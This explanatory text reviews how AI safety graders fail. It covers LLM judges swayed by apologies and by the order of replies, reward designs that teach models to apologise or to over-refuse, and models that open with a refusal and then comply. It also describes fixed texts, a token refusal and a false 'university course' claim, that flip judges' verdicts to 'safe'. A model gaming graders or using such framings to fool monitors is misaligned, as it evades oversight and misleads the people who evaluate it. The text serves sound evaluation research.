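An intervention needs a safety constraint on its effects, because it can do damage even when the motive is good. An engineer might let an agent give up its own access but never remove anyone else's. If an agent has to stop a suspicious payment, the software could hold the payment for an hour, alert the account's owner and let a person release it. A mistake would then delay the payment by an hour. Fixed permissions can enforce these limits whatever reason the agent gives.

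An agent that refuses before it starts leaves everything as it was, but one that refuses halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave both the old and the new system incomplete. Like the drone that stored a landing plan before each step, an agent could save a copy of the records before changing them, along with a tested procedure for restoring them. If it later declined to continue, software could run that procedure, so the agent would not have to work out how to stop safely.

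## Safety graders swayed by apology and tone

Researchers rarely read every output when they measure safety. They score outputs with a grader, which is a set of rules or, more often, another language model (a "judge"). If the grader gives higher scores for signs of safety, such as an apology, the reported scores will be wrong, and a model trained on them will learn to produce those signs. Other measures had similar gaps. Distance scores for pedestrian forecasts did not account for collisions, and task success did not account for how hard two robot arms squeezed a box.

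### How a grader's error becomes a training error

In this constructed example, a grader scores replies for safety from 0 to 10. It judges the content correctly but adds 3 points for an apology. A user asks how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products.

| Reply | True safety | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns which products react and what to do after exposure | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Apologises, then gives part of the method | 6 | 3 | 9 |

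The grader prefers the second reply, which is less safe. A model trained on such preferences learns that an apology with part of the method scores higher than a good warning.

Now suppose the model writes thousands of replies. Half of them contain an apology, and true safety is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both halves. The developers train on every reply that scores above 9. An apologetic reply needs a true safety above 6, so 40% of them qualify. The others need a true safety above 9, so only 10% qualify. Apologies therefore appear in 80% of the selected replies, up from 50% of all replies. The average true safety of the selected replies is 8.3. A grader without the bonus could have selected the same number with an average of 8.75.

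Reinforcement learning has the same effect. As in PACT's training of robot policies, the ideal result multiplies each old probability by an exponential factor. Here the factor is exp(score/β), and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. If two replies are equally safe and equally likely, but an apology raises one's score by 3 points, training with β = 1 makes the apologetic reply exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as the other.

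*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward of this kind, which treats any reply containing a refusal pattern as a refusal. On a risky request, a refusal earns 3 points and any other reply loses 3, so an apology followed by harmful help would earn the full 3 points. On a harmless request, a refusal loses 1.5 points and any other reply earns 1.5. If a model cannot tell which kind of request it has and puts the chance of risk at p, refusing pays when

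6p > 3(1 − p), or p > 1/3.

For requests labelled ambiguous, a refusal earns 2 points and an answer 0.5, whatever the accompanying image contains. The model is therefore likely to refuse many requests that are probably harmless. A second version of the reward removes this incentive by lowering the score for a refusal from 2 to −0.2.

### Apologies and other artefacts

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured how strongly such signs affect real judges. They asked 11 language models to pick the safer of two replies or call a tie. The 2,303 pairs of replies, which people had also judged, covered child sexual abuse material, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm.

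The researchers then added "artefacts" that don't change how safe a reply's content is. They put an apology before the reply, cited a fake authority, ended with an offer of further help, or reworded the reply at greater length. The fifth artefact was swapping the order of the two replies.

In the first test, a judge compared a reply with a copy of the same reply with an artefact added, so the right answer was always a tie. The result is the share of comparisons that the altered copy won minus the share that the original won. The second test, which was closer to ordinary use, compared replies from two models and measured how much one model's win rate changed when all its replies had the artefact. The table gives results for seven of the judges. In the position column, a positive number means the judge favoured the reply shown first.

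| Judge | Apology, identical replies | Apology, change in win rate | Position, change in win rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 points | −4 points | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 points | −15 points | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 points | −29 points | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 6 points | 18 points | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46% | 4 points | −16 points | 70% |
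| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 point | 13 points | 62% |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points | 0 points | 62% |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy as safer. The effect was smaller when the replies differed in other ways, but an apology still changed the win rate by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. A shift of 15 points could easily make the less safe of two models look safer. Longer wording and offers of help had little effect in the second test, and fake sources tended to lower a model's win rate.

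How often a model agreed with people did not predict how well it resisted apologies. Llama 3 70B agreed with them most often but strongly favoured copies of replies that included an apology, while Command R Plus agreed least often and was barely swayed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if 80% of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge can score well by looking for apologies, and its score won't show that it did.

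### Panels of judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into panels that decided by majority vote. The best panel was Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose it partly because Llama favoured the first reply about as strongly as Claude favoured the second, so the two biases could offset each other. The panel was much less sensitive to artefacts than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected it.

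A panel can cancel a bias only if its members are biased in different directions, but nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copies. The researchers also picked the panel's members using biases measured on the same data, so the panel might do less well on new replies.

Judges can also disagree about what safety means. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to classify questions as safe, unsafe or dual-use. On questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, the share called safe ranged from 13% for Gemma, which mostly chose "dual-use", to 81% for Llama. On questions about violence and similar subjects, it ranged only from 0% to 7%. When the same models judged replies to the first group of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of them unsafe on the ground that a language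 model should not give such advice. Most of the other judges did not, so a majority vote would overrule Haiku without establishing which view was right.

### Newer judges and a change of prompt

In September 2026, Zhou, Ye and colleagues repeated this kind of test in *Style Over Substance* on eight judges, including some that companies use to filter real conversations. They added a fixed text before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, leaving the reply itself unchanged. One text was a token refusal that went on to present the harmful content as hypothetical. Another claimed that the material was for a university safety course.

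The table gives the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that each text changed to "safe". The last column shows how often the judge gave different verdicts when it received the same input three times.

| Judge | Token refusal | University course | Variation on identical input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
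| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

These texts barely affected the last two judges, so resistance is possible. Specialised training doesn't guarantee it, since Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are both purpose-built safety models.

The first two rows show the same model with different prompts. The general prompt already included instructions to judge content and not tone, and a warning that a refusal followed by operational detail is unsafe. The other prompt was shorter and limited to specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. It cut the error roughly tenfold, although the experiment does not isolate which difference between the prompts mattered. Asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict reduced the error only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

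Texts that only changed the tone, such as a disclaimer or a paragraph of ethical reflection, had smaller effects. On average they changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts under the general prompt and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. The general-purpose judges were all small or mid-range models, so the results may not apply to the most capable ones.

The habit probably comes from training data in which refusals tend to be labeled "safe". *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) calls this habit the refusal-cue shortcut and tests nine safety models for it, using the most common refusal phrases from a training dataset.

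### Counting refusals by keyword

The simplest grader searches each reply for stock refusal phrases. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I cannot", "I apologize" and "an AI language model". A search takes little compute and, unlike a judge model, can't refuse to grade an alarming text. But it counts an apology followed by help as a refusal, and an evasion that uses no listed phrase as compliance. The list also includes "I don't", so "I don't see a problem with that" would count as a refusal. People therefore reviewed the replies after the search in that experiment.

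*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword grader with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. The keyword grader agreed with the experts on 62%. It labeled 53.2% of the harmless replies harmful and missed 13.2% of the harmful ones. GPT-4 missed the same share but labeled only 4.8% of the harmless replies harmful. These rates imply about 33 false alarms and 5 misses for the keyword grader, compared with 3 and 5 for GPT-4. In an earlier test, *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that a rule-based grader agreed with experts only 56.0% of the time.

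Here the keyword grader made the models look less safe than they were. It can also make a model look safer than it is. It would do this with GPT-5 mini, which in Jordan's tests often opened with a stock refusal phrase and then answered anyway.

Learned judges do better, but overall accuracy can overstate their reliability when harmful replies are rare. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the judge from JailbreakBench classified 85.5% of one set of replies correctly. But only 64.7% of the replies it flagged as harmful actually were, so more than a third of the attacks it counted as successful had failed.

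### Safe answers from reasoning that missed the risk

Even a perfect grader of answers cannot tell whether a model refused for the right reason. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, tested this with models that write out their reasoning. Their benchmark has 2,000 questions, each with notes on the risks that a careful reader should find. It covers three kinds of mistake:

- **Over-sensitivity** (200 questions): the model treats a harmless part of the request as dangerous because another part is.
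- **Cognitive shortcut** (1,200 questions): the model notices an obvious risk and overlooks a subtler one.
- **Risk omission** (600 questions): the model misses the risk altogether.

In one example, a user with a drug business asks how to launder money and how to legally ship restricted items. The model correctly refuses the first request, but it treats the second as criminal too.

Each model answered every question five times. A grader judged whether each answer was safe, then separately judged whether the reasoning had correctly identified all the risks. The table includes one model from the larger leaderboard that Zheng and colleagues published later.

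| Model | Safe answers | Risks identified correctly | Correct in all five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (later leaderboard) | 99.3% | 54.6% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.5% | 35.3% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.6% | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.1% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.1% | 5.9% | 0.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 gave safe answers in 94.6% of its replies but reasoned correctly about the risks in only 38.0%, so at least 56.6% of the replies combined a safe answer with reasoning that missed or misjudged a risk. A grader that saw only the answers would have passed all of them. Cognitive shortcuts were the hardest category, and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning there was correct only 20.8% of the time.

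Zheng and colleagues kept only questions on which the problem had appeared in at least three of a group of five models that included DeepSeek-R1, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. The scores come from a learned judge, GPT-4o, which matched the majority vote of five experts on 93.7% of 2,000 replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the majority vote on only 82.8%.

Across the benchmark, models that identified more risks also gave more safe answers. Size may explain part of this, since larger models tended to do better at both. *AURA-Eval* (2026) reports a related result for agents, whose unsafe actions fell most sharply when they explicitly assessed a risk. Just noticing the risk was not enough to make their actions safe.

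Training can improve a model's answers much more than its reasoning. After Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on examples of careful safety reasoning, its rate of safe answers rose from 41.1% to 80.5%, but it still identified the risks correctly only 17.3% of the time. The largest model they trained, Qwen3-32B, improved slightly on both measures but became more over-sensitive, and its accuracy on that category fell from 57.0% to 49.8%.

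### Training on one safety score

In *SAVeR²* (November 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, using a single score for whether the response was safe. On the *Beyond Safe Answers* questions, safe answers rose from 85.1% to 98.3%, but correct risk identification fell from 38.4% to 12.3%, a decline that an evaluation of answers alone would have missed.

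That outcome was not typical. The same training improved risk identification in the two smaller models, and another reinforcement learning method improved it slightly in the 14B model. This failure can therefore occur with a single score, but it does not always.

Sun and colleagues replaced the single score with four:

reward = risk assessed in the reasoning + no harmful content + reasoning consistent with the answer + useful answer.

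Sun and colleagues also added a short stage of supervised training and changed how they chose the training data, so the four scores are not the only difference. The resulting 14B model gave 99.8% safe answers and identified the risks correctly in 76.3% of cases. GPT-4o supplied the training scores and was also the original grader for *Beyond Safe Answers*. If they used it for the final test too, some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's preferences. A test with a different model or human graders would show whether it does.

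### Harmful steps after recognising the request

Reasoning can also contain harmful content. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Guard*, observed that a model may recognise malicious intent while restating the request, then write harmful steps later in its reasoning. They suggest that training on simple refusals teaches the model to refuse in its final answer without correcting its tendency to follow instructions as it reasons. Some services let users read the reasoning, so users may see dangerous details before the model refuses. *Chain of Risk* calls these "leak" cases and also describes the reverse, in which harmless-looking reasoning leads to an unsafe answer.

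Wang and colleagues' ReasoningGuard looks for the point where the model stops restating the request and starts exploring answers. There it inserts a reminder to act responsibly and to ask whether it should answer at all. It then generates several continuations and keeps the one that pays the most attention to the reminder, as measured by the model's internal attention scores. Those scores are another indirect sign of safety, but continuations with high scores were almost always harmless. The method does not train the model on the scores, so the model has no chance to learn to raise them without becoming safer.

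However, grading the reasoning has a limit. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora found that a probe on a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning could predict whether it would refuse, with an AUC of at least 0.85. If the model has largely settled on a response by then, a well-written risk assessment may not cause the refusal. Rewarding such assessments could teach the model to write them without using them to decide how to respond.

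### Where a learned judge is still needed

Developers can avoid many of these errors by grading what an output does. Fixed code can detect a collision, an invalid patient record or a forbidden tool call, and an apology doesn't change the result. After an agent's run, the grader can check the bank balance or which files were deleted. This works only if someone specifies what counts as a violation and the software can detect it.

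No such rule can decide whether an explanation of chemistry would help someone make a weapon, or whether financial advice is reckless. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) argues that safety evaluation at scale depends on learned judges because there is no single correct answer to check against. It also finds that judges largely keep applying their own definition of safety when the prompt gives them a different one. A hospital that permits frank discussion of overdoses therefore can't assume a judge will follow its policy just because the prompt contains it.

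Asking graders a narrower question can help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking whether a reply contains a particular kind of harm instead of which reply is safer. Zhou and colleagues' content-only prompt shows how much the prompt's wording can matter. Zhou and colleagues also recommend adding their fixed texts to the replies under test and publishing the share of verdicts that change.

People still have to check the judge, because two judges can agree and both be wrong. Nawal and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator on 86.0% of harm labels and, on a separate set of 125 replies, with a Claude judge on 98.4%. The different sets may explain some of the gap, but so could mistakes that the two judges share.

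Human labels can also be wrong. People reviewed 100 changed verdicts for Zhou and colleagues, confirmed 90 as the judge's errors, and traced the other 10 to wrong labels in the original benchmark. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) add in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that vague instructions lead annotators to interpret the same criterion differently, so a judge's agreement with them may not show that it measures the right thing.

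The measured error also depends on which replies people check. In the constructed example, the grader overrates random replies by 1.5 points on average but those selected for training by 2.4, because more of the selected replies contain an apology. Reviewers who read only a random sample would underestimate the grader's error on the replies the model learns from.
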